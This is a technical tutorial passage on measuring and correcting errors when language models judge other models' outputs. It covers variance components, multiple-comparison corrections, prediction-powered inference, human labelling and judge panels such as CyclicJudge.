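| Question | Some questions are harder for every system | More questions average it out |
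| Backbone | Some backbones are more lenient with every system | It moves absolute scores but cancels in a comparison |
| Backbone × system | Some backbones favour particular systems | It changes gaps and can reverse the order |
| Residual | Reruns differ, and other effects remain | More questions and more runs average it out |

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on this method for language-model ratings, also distinguishes components that reorder the rated items from components that move all the scores up or down. Another component, question × system, reflects variation in which questions each system is good at. Both this component and question × backbone average out over more questions.

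Estimating the residual requires repeat runs, which can go wrong unnoticed. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) ran each judgment three times through a service that stored earlier replies. At first, the repeats were exact copies of the stored reply in 99.8% of cases, which made the judges look perfectly consistent. Anand noticed this from the replies' ID numbers.

The size of a component matters less than how much of it remains in the average score. Zhu and colleagues published the components for each of their five systems. These are the figures for GPT-5.2 on MT-Bench, with one answer per question and one judge:

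| Component | Variance of a single score | Variance of the 80-question average |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.634 | 0.0079 |
| Repeated answers | 0.076 | 0.0009 |
| Judge | 0.339 | 0.339 |
| Residual | 0.564 | 0.0071 |

In a single score, the question and residual variance components are larger than the judge component, but averaging over 80 questions divides them by 80. The judge component doesn't shrink, because the same judge scores every question, so it makes up over 95% of the variance of the average. Leaving out the judge component would reduce the standard error from 0.60 points to about 0.13.

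Zhu and colleagues fitted their model to one system at a time, so the judge row mixes general leniency with favouritism towards particular systems. Their published averages are enough to separate the two. Across the five systems, about 61% of the judge variance shifts all the systems' scores together, and the other 39% differs between systems. A leaderboard from a single judge is therefore less risky than the table suggests, but the risk is still large. Part of the 39% comes from the weakest of the five judges, Qwen 2.5 7B, which gave all five systems nearly the same score.

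For a comparison between systems, Anand gives the error variance as

σ²(question × system)/n_q + σ²(backbone × system)/n_b + σ²(three-way)/(n_q × n_b) + σ²(residual)/(n_q × n_b × n_r)

where n_q, n_b and n_r are the numbers of questions, backbones and runs. The second term doesn't contain n_q, so more questions can't shrink it. On MT-Bench questions, with one judge and a scale from 0 to 5, the smallest difference Anand could reliably detect was 0.63 points with 30 questions and still 0.54 with 80. All 17 improvements on MT-Bench that Anand collected from published papers were smaller than that.

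Those limits are probably too pessimistic for a careful evaluator. Anand's nine judges included a deliberately weak one and an outdated one, which inflates the backbone × system component. With only the six current judges, reliability on MT-Bench could reach 0.80 instead of 0.60, where 1 is perfect. The limits also describe a judge picked at random from the group, but a particular backbone's bias towards a system is a fixed error, which an evaluator can measure directly with a swap.

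In safety testing, the choice of judge can matter more than the choice of questions. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* analysed three judges' scores for 141 answers to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences in how strict the judges were overall accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and their disagreements about particular answers accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the judges' prompt on its own accounted for less than 0.5%. In this analysis and another on political content, standard errors calculated the usual way were 53% to 70% too small. The study treated each answer as a separate item, so it can't show how much of the 16.7% came from judges favouring or penalising particular systems.

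Researchers usually estimate the components with a mixed model, a form of regression that allows for groups of related scores. The NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) recommends such models for AI benchmarks partly because they also estimate how difficult each question is. The model has to include the right groups. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) first grouped the questions of a multiple-choice test only by subject and got a standard error of 1.57 points for the difference between two language models. Adding a term for each question lowered it to 1.30, close to the 1.28 from a simple paired comparison.

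With only two backbones, a variance component for the backbone is nearly worthless because it is estimated from a single difference. The shift and the interaction, each reported with its interval, are more useful.

### Many comparisons produce false alarms

A swap test can easily produce dozens of results. Three backbones and five systems give 15 shifts, plus 30 interactions between pairs of systems. At the 5% level, some will look significant by chance. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models and tested all six pairs. At least one pair showed a statistically significant difference in 19% of the simulations.

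*Holm's correction* keeps the chance of even one false alarm at 5% or below. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With 18 tests, the smallest must be below 0.05/18, or 0.0028, the next below 0.05/17, and so on. The first p-value that misses its threshold counts as non-significant, and so do all later ones. When Mandujano Reyes compared six models from 2023 and 2024 on 1,497 questions, five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before this correction and three after it.

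The *Benjamini–Hochberg* method is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results, which suits a search through many topics for differences between two backbones. Zhang and Yang applied it to 11 results. In one of them, Gemma 4 had seemed stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.30 standard deviations on a small set of test proposals (p ≈ 0.045). That difference was no longer significant after the correction, and on a larger set it was only the 0.11 mentioned earlier.

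Either correction works only if it covers every comparison the evaluator made, including the uninteresting ones. *evalci* enforces this by testing all pairs of models and correcting for all of them. Naming the one or two most important comparisons before the swap also helps, because they can then be tested without correcting for 40 others.

### Eighteen upgrade tests

Yang and colleagues used these methods to ask whether newer or larger judges are better. They tested four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases from the company MiniMax, from M2 to M2.7, on four datasets with human labels.

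| Dataset | Items | Task |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 419 | Choose the better of two answers, with misleading cases |
| PandaLM | 894 | Choose the better of two answers |
| Chatbot Arena sample | 1,997 | Choose the better of two answers |
| Judge's Verdict sample | 200 | Rate one answer on three levels |

Yang and colleagues compared each model with the next one in its line, using exact McNemar tests. Here b and c count the items that only one of the two judges got right, so the tests measure changes in accuracy, not leniency. Three steps in each of two lines, on four datasets, would give 24 tests, but they report 18. They probably left out Judge's Verdict, the only dataset in which the judge doesn't choose between two answers.

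After Holm's correction, two of the 18 differences were significant, both between Qwen3 1.7B and 4B, one on LLMBar and one on Chatbot Arena. On LLMBar, accuracy rose from 46.3%, slightly worse than guessing, to 61.7%. None of the nine MiniMax tests was significant even before the correction, and accuracy never changed by more than 2.2 points from one MiniMax release to the next.

This doesn't establish that the MiniMax releases are interchangeable. Yang and colleagues set no tolerance in advance and ran no equivalence test, and LLMBar is too small for a strict one. If two releases differed in correctness on 12% of its 419 items, their accuracy would have to differ by about 4.7 points for a single test to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Holm's correction would raise that threshold. Even equal accuracy wouldn't show that the releases are interchangeable, because they could still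 make different mistakes.

The results also don't prove that size matters more than release date. One line has significant steps and the other has none, but concluding from this that the lines differ is the same mistake as comparing two systems' shifts by their significance. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't compare the two lines directly.

The tests left out items where either judge's verdict was unreadable, because McNemar's test needs verdicts from both judges and filling in a default can create a false shift. Suppose two verifiers check 1,000 claims and disagree on 80 of them, split 40–40. On another 50 of the 1,000, the new verifier's output is unreadable, and the pipeline records these as rejections. If the old verifier accepted 35 of those 50, the split becomes 75–40. McNemar's statistic rises from 0 to 10.7, and the new verifier appears 3.5 points stricter because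 of its formatting.

Excluding those 50 claims removes the false shift. To see how much the exclusion could matter, the evaluator can count all 50 as rejections and then all 50 as acceptances. In this example, the new verifier ranges from 3.5 points stricter to 1.5 points more lenient.

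## How do human labels show which model is right, and correct the score?

In the swap, backbone A accepted 70% of 1,000 saved claims and backbone B accepted 64%. The difference doesn't show which rate is closer to the truth, and both could be too high or both too low. To find out, people have to read some of the claims and their sources and decide for themselves which claims to accept.

### Which claims should people label?

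A and B disagreed on only 120 claims, so a random sample of 200 would contain about 24 disagreements. Labeling all 120 is more efficient. The evaluator also needs labels for claims where A and B agree, because both may be wrong. Suppose people label every disagreement and a random tenth of the rest.

| Verdicts | Claims | Labelled | Supported, according to people | Weight of each label | Estimated supported claims |
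|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 610 | 61 | 58 | 10 | 580 |
| Both reject | 270 | 27 | 3 | 10 | 30 |
| Only A accepts | 90 | 90 | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| Only B accepts | 30 | 30 | 15 | 1 | 15 |

Each weight is 1 divided by the chance that people labelled the claim. The weighted total is 685 supported claims, or 68.5%. A is right on about 895 claims and B on about 865. The difference comes entirely from the disagreements, where A is right 75 times and B 45 times. Disagreements make up 58% of the labelled sample, so without the weights A's specificity would come out at 54% instead of 81%. The 68.5% estimate still has a margin of error of over 4 points, because each label on a claim the models agree on stands for ten claims.

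Crayton's study of an automatic scorer for made-up claims, discussed earlier, shows how much the choice of sample can matter. For one type of prompt, a reference rater confirmed 67% of the scorer's flags in a sample with many difficult cases and 96% in a balanced sample. Both samples were small, but an evaluator who reported 67% as the scorer's general precision would probably have been far off.

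The sample should include claims from every evaluated system, since the verifier's error rates may differ between them. Detecting such differences takes many labels. Crayton estimates that distinguishing a false-alarm rate of 20% from one of 30% takes about 292 truly negative cases per group, which here are unsupported claims.

Labellers shouldn't see the verifier's verdict, because it may sway them, as GPT-4o's labels may have swayed the TREC assessors. Ideally, they also shouldn't know which system wrote each claim or which result the evaluator expects.

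### Why an agreement rate is not enough

Many evaluators use such labels to calculate a judge's agreement rate. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) compared about 541,000 judgments from 21 judge models with reference labels on three benchmarks. On MT-Bench, the judges chose the same answer as people 79% to 85% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement like the earlier similarity measure for two models, was only 0.38 to 0.51.

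Norman and colleagues attribute this gap of 34 to 41 points to chance agreement, which they put at about one third. But with that figure, 85% agreement gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.78. The rest of the gap probably comes from comparisons that people called a tie, which the agreement rate leaves out but kappa seems to include.

Their warning about raw agreement still applies to support rates. If 90% of claims have support, a verifier that accepts every claim agrees with people 90% of the time but has a kappa of zero.

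The judges' rankings also changed between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth by kappa on MT-Bench, where the labels are people's preferences, but 20th on JudgeBench, where the labels mark objectively correct answers. MiniMax M2.7 went from 17th to fifth. Scores on MT-Bench were close together, so small differences moved a judge several places. The reasoning models also ran with their reasoning switched off. Even so, a high public ranking as a judge is weak evidence that a model checks citations well, so the labels should come from the pipeline's own claims.

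Consistency between runs can't replace human labels either, because a model can be consistently biased. Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992, which is almost perfect, but it favored the answer in one of the two positions in 69% of comparisons, even though every pair appeared in both orders.

### Correcting the score with sensitivity and specificity

If the evaluator knows how often a verifier makes each kind of mistake, the error formula from earlier can run backwards. Collecting the terms that contain the true rate p gives

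observed = (Se + Sp − 1) × p + (1 − Sp)

and solving for p gives the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, which dates from 1978 and comes from medical screening:

p = (observed + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The strict verifier (Se 0.85, Sp 0.97) reported 60.4% for a system with a true rate of 70%. The correction recovers the true rate:

(0.604 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.574 / 0.82 = 0.70

The lenient verifier's 69.5% also becomes 70%, so the nine-point difference between the two disappears.

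The correction requires a verifier that beats random guessing, meaning it is more likely to accept a supported claim than an unsupported one. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states this condition as a true-positive rate above the false-positive rate. If the two rates are nearly equal, the correction's denominator is close to zero, so a small error in the observed rate becomes a large error in the corrected one.

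In practice, sensitivity and specificity are estimates too. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as

[observed × (1 − observed)/n + (1 − p)² × Sp × (1 − Sp)/m₀ + p² × Se × (1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

where n is the number of claims the verifier scored, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled claims that turned out to be unsupported and supported. Suppose the verifier scores 1,000 claims, and people label another 200 random claims from the same system, 140 of them supported. If sensitivity and specificity were known exactly, the 95% interval would be 3.7 points either side of the corrected rate. Estimating them from 200 labels widens it to 6.5 points. (These intervals treat claims as independent, so real ones would be wider.)

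That result is disappointing, because averaging the 200 human labels without the verifier gives 6.4 points. Lee and colleagues found a similar result on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. None of the seven judges they examined was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat human labels alone, even with an unlimited number of judged items. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

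### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* uses the same labels without estimating sensitivity or specificity. Continuing the example:

1. The verifier scores the 1,000 claims and accepts 60.4%.
2. People label the 200 random claims, and the verifier checks those too. People find support for 140. The verifier accepts 121, of which 119 are supported and 2 are not.
3. The average human-minus-model difference is (140 − 121)/200, or +9.5 points.
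4. Adding this to the verifier's score gives 60.4 + 9.5 = 69.9%.

A tuned version, PPI++, relies on the verifier only as much as its accuracy justifies:

estimate = human rate on the labelled claims + λ × (verifier's rate on the 1,000 claims − verifier's rate on the labelled claims)

Setting λ to 1 gives the plain method, and setting it to 0 gives the average of the human labels. The best value here is about 0.6.

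| Method | Estimate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier alone | 60.4% | ±3.0 points |
| 200 human labels alone | 70.0% | ±6.4 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 69.9% | ±6.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 69.9% | ±5.4 points |
| PPI++ | 69.9% | ±4.5 points |

Only the narrowest interval misses the true rate. PPI++ is as precise as about 390 human labels alone.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that with large samples, plain prediction-powered inference (PPI) is more precise than Rogan–Gladen for any imperfect judge that beats guessing, and that PPI++ with the best λ is at least as precise as either. They also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes, using 10% of them (40 to 50 votes) as labels. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide for PPI++, 35 to 44 for plain PPI and 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen. But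 the two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, were poor at this task, with a Youden's index (Se + Sp − 1) of 0.14 to 0.46. The human labels alone would have given an interval about 25 points wide, so adding the judges did not narrow it.

Prediction-powered inference needs labels from a random sample of the claims it corrects. If the evaluator labelled extra disagreements, each difference in step 3 needs its weight. Rogan–Gladen can use older labels, as long as the verifier's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. Suppose a new system has a true support rate of 40%, so the strict verifier reports 35.8%. Adding the old system's correction of 9.5 points gives 45.3%, which is too high because the new system has fewer supported claims that the verifier could wrongly reject. Rogan–Gladen gives exactly 40%. This is Lee and colleagues' main argument for Rogan–Gladen.

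### Why pooled error rates can make a comparison worse

That argument depends on the verifier having the same error rates for both systems. Suppose its specificity is 0.97 for both, but its sensitivity is 0.80 for system A and 0.90 for system B, perhaps because A cites more tables.

| | System A | System B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 70.0% | 65.0% | +5.0 points |
| Observed rate | 56.9% | 59.6% | −2.7 points |
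| Corrected with the pooled sensitivity, 0.85 | 65.7% | 69.0% | −3.2 points |
| Corrected with each system's own sensitivity | 70.0% | 65.0% | +5.0 points |

The pooled correction moves both scores closer to the truth on average, but it leaves the wrong system ahead. It divides every gap between scores by Se + Sp − 1, which is below 1, so it magnifies the differential bias along with the real difference.

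In Fiedler's biology comparison from earlier, Gemma 3 truly led Qwen 2.5 by 4.8 points, but Rogan–Gladen with shared error rates put it 33.0 points behind with one judge and 21.8 behind with the other. These deficits were roughly two to three times as large as those in the judges' raw scores, and neither interval included zero. Using separate error rates for each model removed this false confidence, but one of the resulting intervals ran from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points with one judge and 13.7 with the other. Because the two overestimates are so similar, an unlucky draw of labelled questions may be the cause.

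The labels showed a warning sign, because the judges' Youden's index was only 0.09 and 0.18 for Gemma 3's answers, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen's. But an evaluator can't rely on seeing such a sign, because on maths questions the index did not differ significantly between the models. Their true scores on those questions were 0.3 points apart, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 5.7 to 8.9 points. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and the index for each system, with intervals, and making a weaker claim when these figures look bad.

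### An accurate scorer that misled

The safest way to check a comparison is to label the same cases under both conditions. Crayton did this for a study of how pressure affects made-up claims. Six models answered 180 questions about cities, films and scientists that don't exist, then received different follow-up messages. A neutral message asked the model to reconsider. A "certainty" message expressed confidence in the model's knowledge. A "confidence" message added that the thing exists and asked for an answer without hedging. Another message told the model to assume the thing exists and answer directly.

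The automatic scorer used rules and passed ambiguous answers to DeepSeek V4 Pro. The scorer's F1 of 0.916 would have satisfied many evaluators. To check the comparisons, Crayton chose 300 combinations of model and question and had two language models, Mistral Large 3 and MiniMax M3, label the 1,200 answers to all four messages. The study has no human labels. The table gives the difference in how often the models made unsupported claims.

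| Comparison | Automatic scorer | Mistral Large 3 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty minus neutral | +9.3 points | +2.3 points | +2.3 points |
| Confidence minus neutral | +11.3 points | +7.0 points | +10.7 points |
| Confidence minus "assume it exists" | −16.3 points | −16.7 points | −19.0 points |

Based on the scorer's results alone, a model invents things more often when told that it surely knows the answer. With Mistral's labels, the 95% interval for that effect is −3.2 to +7.8 points, so there may be no effect. The scorer overstated the effect by 7.0 points (1.3 to 12.8).

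The crossed raters matter most for the confidence message. The scorer overstated the message's effect by 4.3 points compared with Mistral, but by only 0.6 compared with MiniMax. The two raters disagreed on 57 of the 1,200 labels, which was enough to change the conclusion about the scorer. Their identical results in the certainty comparison offer limited reassurance, because seven different labels out of 600 would erase the 2.3 points, and the two models may share errors. The study therefore shows that the scorer disagrees with two other models about this effect, not that it is wrong.

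Crayton also tried the Rogan–Gladen correction on the confidence comparison, estimating error rates separately for each message from 48 labelled answers. The correction reduced the difference from +11.3 points to +3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7. Labelling the same cases directly gave a much narrower interval, from +2.1 to +11.8.

The equivalent test for a backbone swap is to have people label two systems' answers to the same questions, then compare the gap between the systems' scores under human labels with the gap under each backbone.

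### Can a model replace a human labeller?

Human labels are expensive, so evaluators often want to use a model as the reference, as Crayton did. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) offers a way to justify this. The test requires at least three people to label the same 50 to 100 items.

The test leaves out one person at a time. Suppose doctor 1 rejects a claim that the model and doctors 2 and 3 accept. With doctor 1 left out, the model matches the remaining doctors better than doctor 1 does, so it gets credit for that item. If both match equally well, both get credit. The model beats doctor 1 if its share of credited items is significantly higher than the doctor's share minus an allowance for how much cheaper the model is. Calderon and colleagues set the allowance at 0.2 for experts and 0.1 for crowd workers. After a correction for multiple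 tests, the model passes if it beats at least half of the people.

On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models from 2024 passed with some prompt. The results depended heavily on the task. In one dataset of summaries, most models passed on coherence and relevance but failed on fluency and consistency. Of these four criteria, consistency is the closest to a verifier's job, because it measures whether a summary agrees with its source.

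The newer *AltRA-Test* doesn't need the same people to label every item, which helps when documents are long and one person may label only a few. It repeatedly draws several human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and checks whether agreement within the group falls by more than a set margin. In 201 combinations of model and dataset, the models passed 71 times, or 95 times if each used its best prompt.

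A pass means the model is about as good as one typical labeller, which doesn't guarantee an unbiased score. Different people's mistakes partly cancel out, but a single model may repeat one mistake across thousands of claims. Neither test checks whether the model's errors favour one system, so a verifier's scores can still need correcting after it passes.

### Choosing a few items to label

*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating how closely a judge's ratings track people's from very few human labels. The method draws 20 random subsets of the items and computes how well the judge agrees with other models on each. People then label only the subset where this agreement is closest to its value on the full dataset.

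The researchers tested this in 75 settings, labeling 5 to 50 of 300 items. The method's average error was 18.7% lower than with random subsets, and it needed 32.5% fewer labels for the same accuracy. When results were averaged over 40 trials, it did better than random choice in 84% of comparisons. In single trials, it did better only 53.8% of the time, and an evaluator normally gets one trial. Most of the benefit comes with 5 or 10 labels. With 50, it did better in about half of the single trials.

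Unlike the corrections above, the method mostly estimates correlations, which can be high even if the judge is far too lenient. Its subset also isn't a random sample, so the human-minus-model difference on those items may not hold for the rest. A random sample with known weights is safer for correcting a support rate.

### When the experts disagree

All these corrections treat the human labels as the truth. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that people don't disagree, or that some rule settles their disagreements. If the labellers are wrong, the corrected score will repeat their error. Suppose a careful panel would accept 70% of a system's claims, and a labeller accepts 92% of those and 10% of the rest. The labels will average 67.4% instead of the true 70%, and so will the corrected score. Collecting more labels from the same labeller would only narrow the interval around 67.4%.

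Any two of SourceCheckup's doctors agreed on about 85% of pairs, so their support rates could differ by up to about 15 points. That makes it worth computing the corrected score separately for each labeller. The same people should also label every system's claims, because giving one system a strict doctor and another a lenient one would add a new bias to the comparison.

A second reading can fix careless labels, but only if it also covers cases where the labeller and the verifier agree. If reviewers check only disputes, as in the TREC check, labels can only change to match the verifier, and errors that the labeller and the verifier share remain uncorrected.

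High disagreement among labellers also makes the alternative annotator test hard to pass, because it is unclear whom the model should match. *AltRA-Test* advises against using its method when chance-corrected agreement is below 0.2. Calderon and colleagues note that a failed test may result from unclear instructions or unqualified labellers, which the evaluator can fix.

Two doctors can reasonably disagree about whether a page supports a claim, for example when the page gives 28.4% and the answer gives "about a third". Suppose three doctors unanimously accept 62% of the claims, unanimously reject 24% and split on the remaining 14%. The support rate is then between 62% and 76%, depending on how the evaluator counts the split claims. Backbone B's 64% and backbone A's 70% both fall within that range.

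## Does using several models remove the bias?

Evaluators can have several models check the same claims and combine their verdicts. This reduces the errors that differ between the models but leaves the errors they share.

Suppose three verifiers are each right on 80% of claims, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is right on

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

or 89.6% of claims. If they always err together, it stays at 80%. Even a moderate correlation removes most of the gain: under the beta-binomial model from earlier, the majority is right on 85.1% of claims with a correlation of 0.2 and on 81.6% with 0.5.

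Averaging the three support rates does not remove a bias that all three verifiers share. If all three are as strict as the strict verifier in the earlier examples (Se 0.85, Sp 0.97), each reports 60.4% for a system with a true rate of 70%, so the average is also 60.4%. A majority vote with independent errors gives 65.8%, because a supported claim now fails only if at least two verifiers reject it. But voting lowers accuracy on claims that each verifier usually gets wrong. If each verifier is right on 40% of the claims based on tables, and their errors are again independent, the majority is right on only 35.2%.

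### More votes from one model

The simplest panel is one model that judges each item several times. Yang and colleagues tried this with Qwen3 1.7B on LLMBar. Accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five, a total gain of about eight of the 419 items. For the Qwen3 models, the correlation between errors in repeated votes was 0.944 to 0.972, so five votes carried little more information than one. The MiniMax models' errors were less correlated, at 0.664 to 0.706, but still far from independent.

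### Different models, similar mistakes

Yang and colleagues also built juries from different model families, all given the same prompt. These juries were less accurate than they would have been if each model had kept its individual accuracy but made its errors independently, so mixing model families did not make the errors independent.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much independence remains among several judges. Nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, took three tests of inference. In two of them, MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether a text implies a statement, contradicts it or does neither, which is close to what a verifier does. In AlphaNLI, the judge picks the better of two explanations. Each test had 1,000 items, and the correct label for each item was the one that 100 people chose most often.

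| Test | Best single judge | Majority of nine | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |

The panel was no better than its best member on MNLI and worse on the other two tests, but finding the best member requires human labels. Without those labels, it is fairer to compare the panel with a typical member. On MNLI, the panel beat its members' average accuracy by about 4.5 points.

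To express the overlap as a number of votes, Kohli uses

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between two judges' errors. On MNLI, r was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

Choosing one judge per model family didn't help. Together, the best judges from the seven families were equivalent to 1.9 independent votes, and in each of the three pairs with the most similar errors, the two judges came from different companies. Weighting the judges by their accuracy raised the MNLI result by only 0.2 points.

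Some of these shared errors may be reasonable answers to ambiguous items, since Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. But on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 votes.

Unanimous verdicts can also be wrong. All nine judges agreed on 319 MNLI items and were wrong on 9.1% of them.

A whole panel of models can also be too strict, and adding another model with the same tendency does not help. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used a jury of three models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The models agreed closely with one another but were consistently stricter than panels of human experts. The researchers later calibrated the jury on 300 expert scores.

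### Where averaging helps

Averaging worked much better when Vaugrante and Hagendorff had models rate the sentiment and toxicity of sentences. They measured how far each judge's average rating was from people's, then did the same for groups of three judges using different models. The groups' mean deviation was 37% smaller for sentiment and 35% smaller for toxicity. These reductions are close to the 1 − 1/√3, or about 42%, expected from averaging three judges whose deviations are independent and centred on zero.

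Part of the benefit came from varying the prompt and rating scale as well as the model. When only the model varied, the reductions were 28% and 19%. Using more than three judges brought little further improvement. The deviations were small to begin with, averaging 0.07 points for sentiment and 0.16 for toxicity on a seven-point scale.

These results are compatible with Kohli's. Kohli counted wrong verdicts on individual items, while Vaugrante and Hagendorff measured the error in an average, where ratings that are too high offset ratings that are too low.

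Biases cancel only partly when most models err in the same direction. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's other experiment, where judges marked answers as right or wrong, seven of the ten models wrongly accepted more answers than they wrongly rejected. Averaging all 60 designs would still overstate the share of correct answers by about 1.3 points.

### CyclicJudge

Having five judges score every answer takes five times as many judge calls as using one. Zhu and colleagues propose CyclicJudge, which uses all five judges but has each score only part of the test.

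To measure each judge's bias, Zhu and colleagues had all five judges score everything. A judge's bias towards a system is its average score for that system minus the panel's average. On MT-Bench, the panel gave Gemini 3 Flash 8.75 out of 10. Gemini gave itself 9.88, a bias of +1.13, and Qwen 2.5 7B gave it 8.02, a bias of −0.73. The five biases for any one system add up to zero by definition.

The assignment then works as follows:

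1. Shuffle the questions, so that no judge ends up with most of one topic.
2. Give the first question to judge 1, the second to judge 2, and so on, returning to judge 1 after judge 5.
3. Average all the scores.

With 80 questions, each judge scores 16. Every judge has equal weight, so their average biases cancel even if the evaluator doesn't know them. The evaluator needs the full set of scores only to measure the biases or test the method.

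Scoring one answer to each MT-Bench question takes 80 judge calls with CyclicJudge and 400 if all five judges score every answer. The standard error of GPT-5.2's MT-Bench score would be 0.60 points with one randomly chosen judge, 0.13 with CyclicJudge, and 0.10 with all five judges. CyclicJudge therefore achieves most of the reduction in standard error with a fifth of the calls.

Zhu and colleagues also compared rankings, using five judge calls per question each time:

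| How the five calls are used | Trials in which the winner differed from the full panel's |
|---|---|
| One judge for the whole test | 51% |
| A random judge for each answer | 33% |
| All five judges on one answer | 27% |
| CyclicJudge, five answers | 20% |

This comparison includes only the cost of judging. CyclicJudge needed five answers per question from each evaluated system, while the design in which all five judges scored the same answer needed only one. If the systems are agents that are expensive to run, having every judge score the same answer may be cheaper.

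A panel helps the ranking more on some benchmarks than on others. On MT-Bench, the five judges split first place among three models. On MindEval, which tests mental-health support in simulated therapy sessions, every judge except Qwen 2.5 7B ranked the models in the same order. The scores still varied widely. GPT-5.2 received 3.39 out of 5 from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 4.51 from Llama 3.3 70B.

A judge's bias on one benchmark may not carry over to another. Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient judge on MT-Bench but stricter than the panel average on MindEval.

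CyclicJudge treats the panel's average as the right answer, so if all five judges are too lenient, its scores will be too lenient as well. It also cancels only each judge's average bias, so a judge that is harsh on particular questions still adds noise.

In a citation pipeline, it makes sense to assign whole answers to verifiers, and to use the same verifier for every system's answer to a given question. The cancellation is then exact only if each answer counts equally. If the rate is pooled over all statements, a verifier that happens to receive the longest answers has more influence.

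### Leaving out a system's own family

Self-preference is an obvious reason to exclude a system's own model, or its whole family, from the panel that scores it. But different panels then score different systems, and the panels may not be equally strict. Zhu and colleagues' MT-Bench scores show how much this can matter:

| Judges | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | Gemini's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 8.75 | 8.72 | +0.03 |
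| All except the system itself | 8.47 | 8.73 | −0.26 |
| The three that are neither system | 8.56 | 8.40 | +0.16 |

Excluding each system's verdict on itself changes the judging panels enough to reverse the order of Gemini and GPT-5.2. Gemini's panel loses its most lenient judge, and GPT-5.2's loses a strict one. GPT-5.2 then moves ahead, although the three judges that remain on both panels score Gemini higher. The leads are too small to show which system is better.

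Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in *DistressBench*, a test of how 25 models respond to users in a suicide or self-harm crisis. Three judges decided by majority whether each reply met criteria written by clinicians. To check for favouritism, the researchers rescored each model from a judge's family without that judge. The two remaining judges then both had to accept a criterion for it to count, so removing a judge lowered scores even for models unrelated to any judge. Those models' scores fell by 7.6 points without Llama 4 Maverick (the most lenient judge), 6.1 without Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.3 without Gemini 3.1 Pro.

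When each model was scored without the judge from its own family, Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 71.6% to 65.3% and Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 68.9% to 67.0%, which reversed their order. Unrelated models lost the same amount, to within half a point, when the same judge was removed, so the reversal came from the change of panel rather than from family bias. Rein and colleagues found no material own-family advantage for any model.

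They also rescored all the models with three new judges. Scores fell by 4.5 points on average, but the top five stayed in the same order. The new panel still contained a Google model, so the rescoring tested whether the ranking was stable but did not test a panel free of related models.

When Awuni and colleagues removed one model family from a balanced panel of four, between 2.2% and 13.4% of the pairwise outcomes changed, depending on which family they removed.

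The safest solution is to use one panel for every system, with no judge related to any of them. If there are too few unrelated models, the evaluator can estimate each judge's strictness and correct for it. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, recommend the many-facet Rasch model, a method from educational testing. For yes-or-no verdicts, it amounts to

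log(P / (1 − P)) = system's ability − question's difficulty − judge's severity

where P is the probability that the judge accepts the answer. The model estimates all three quantities together, so a system doesn't gain from having a lenient panel.

A simpler additive version, which uses average scores instead of log-odds, works on the MT-Bench data. Leaving out each model's score for itself and adjusting for the judges' general leniency puts Gemini ahead again, at 8.68 to GPT-5.2's 8.56.

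This correction works only if the panels overlap. Each judge in the example scored four of the five systems, which allowed the judges' strictness to be compared. If two panels had no judges and no answers in common, there would be no way to tell whether a gap in scores came from the systems or the panels.

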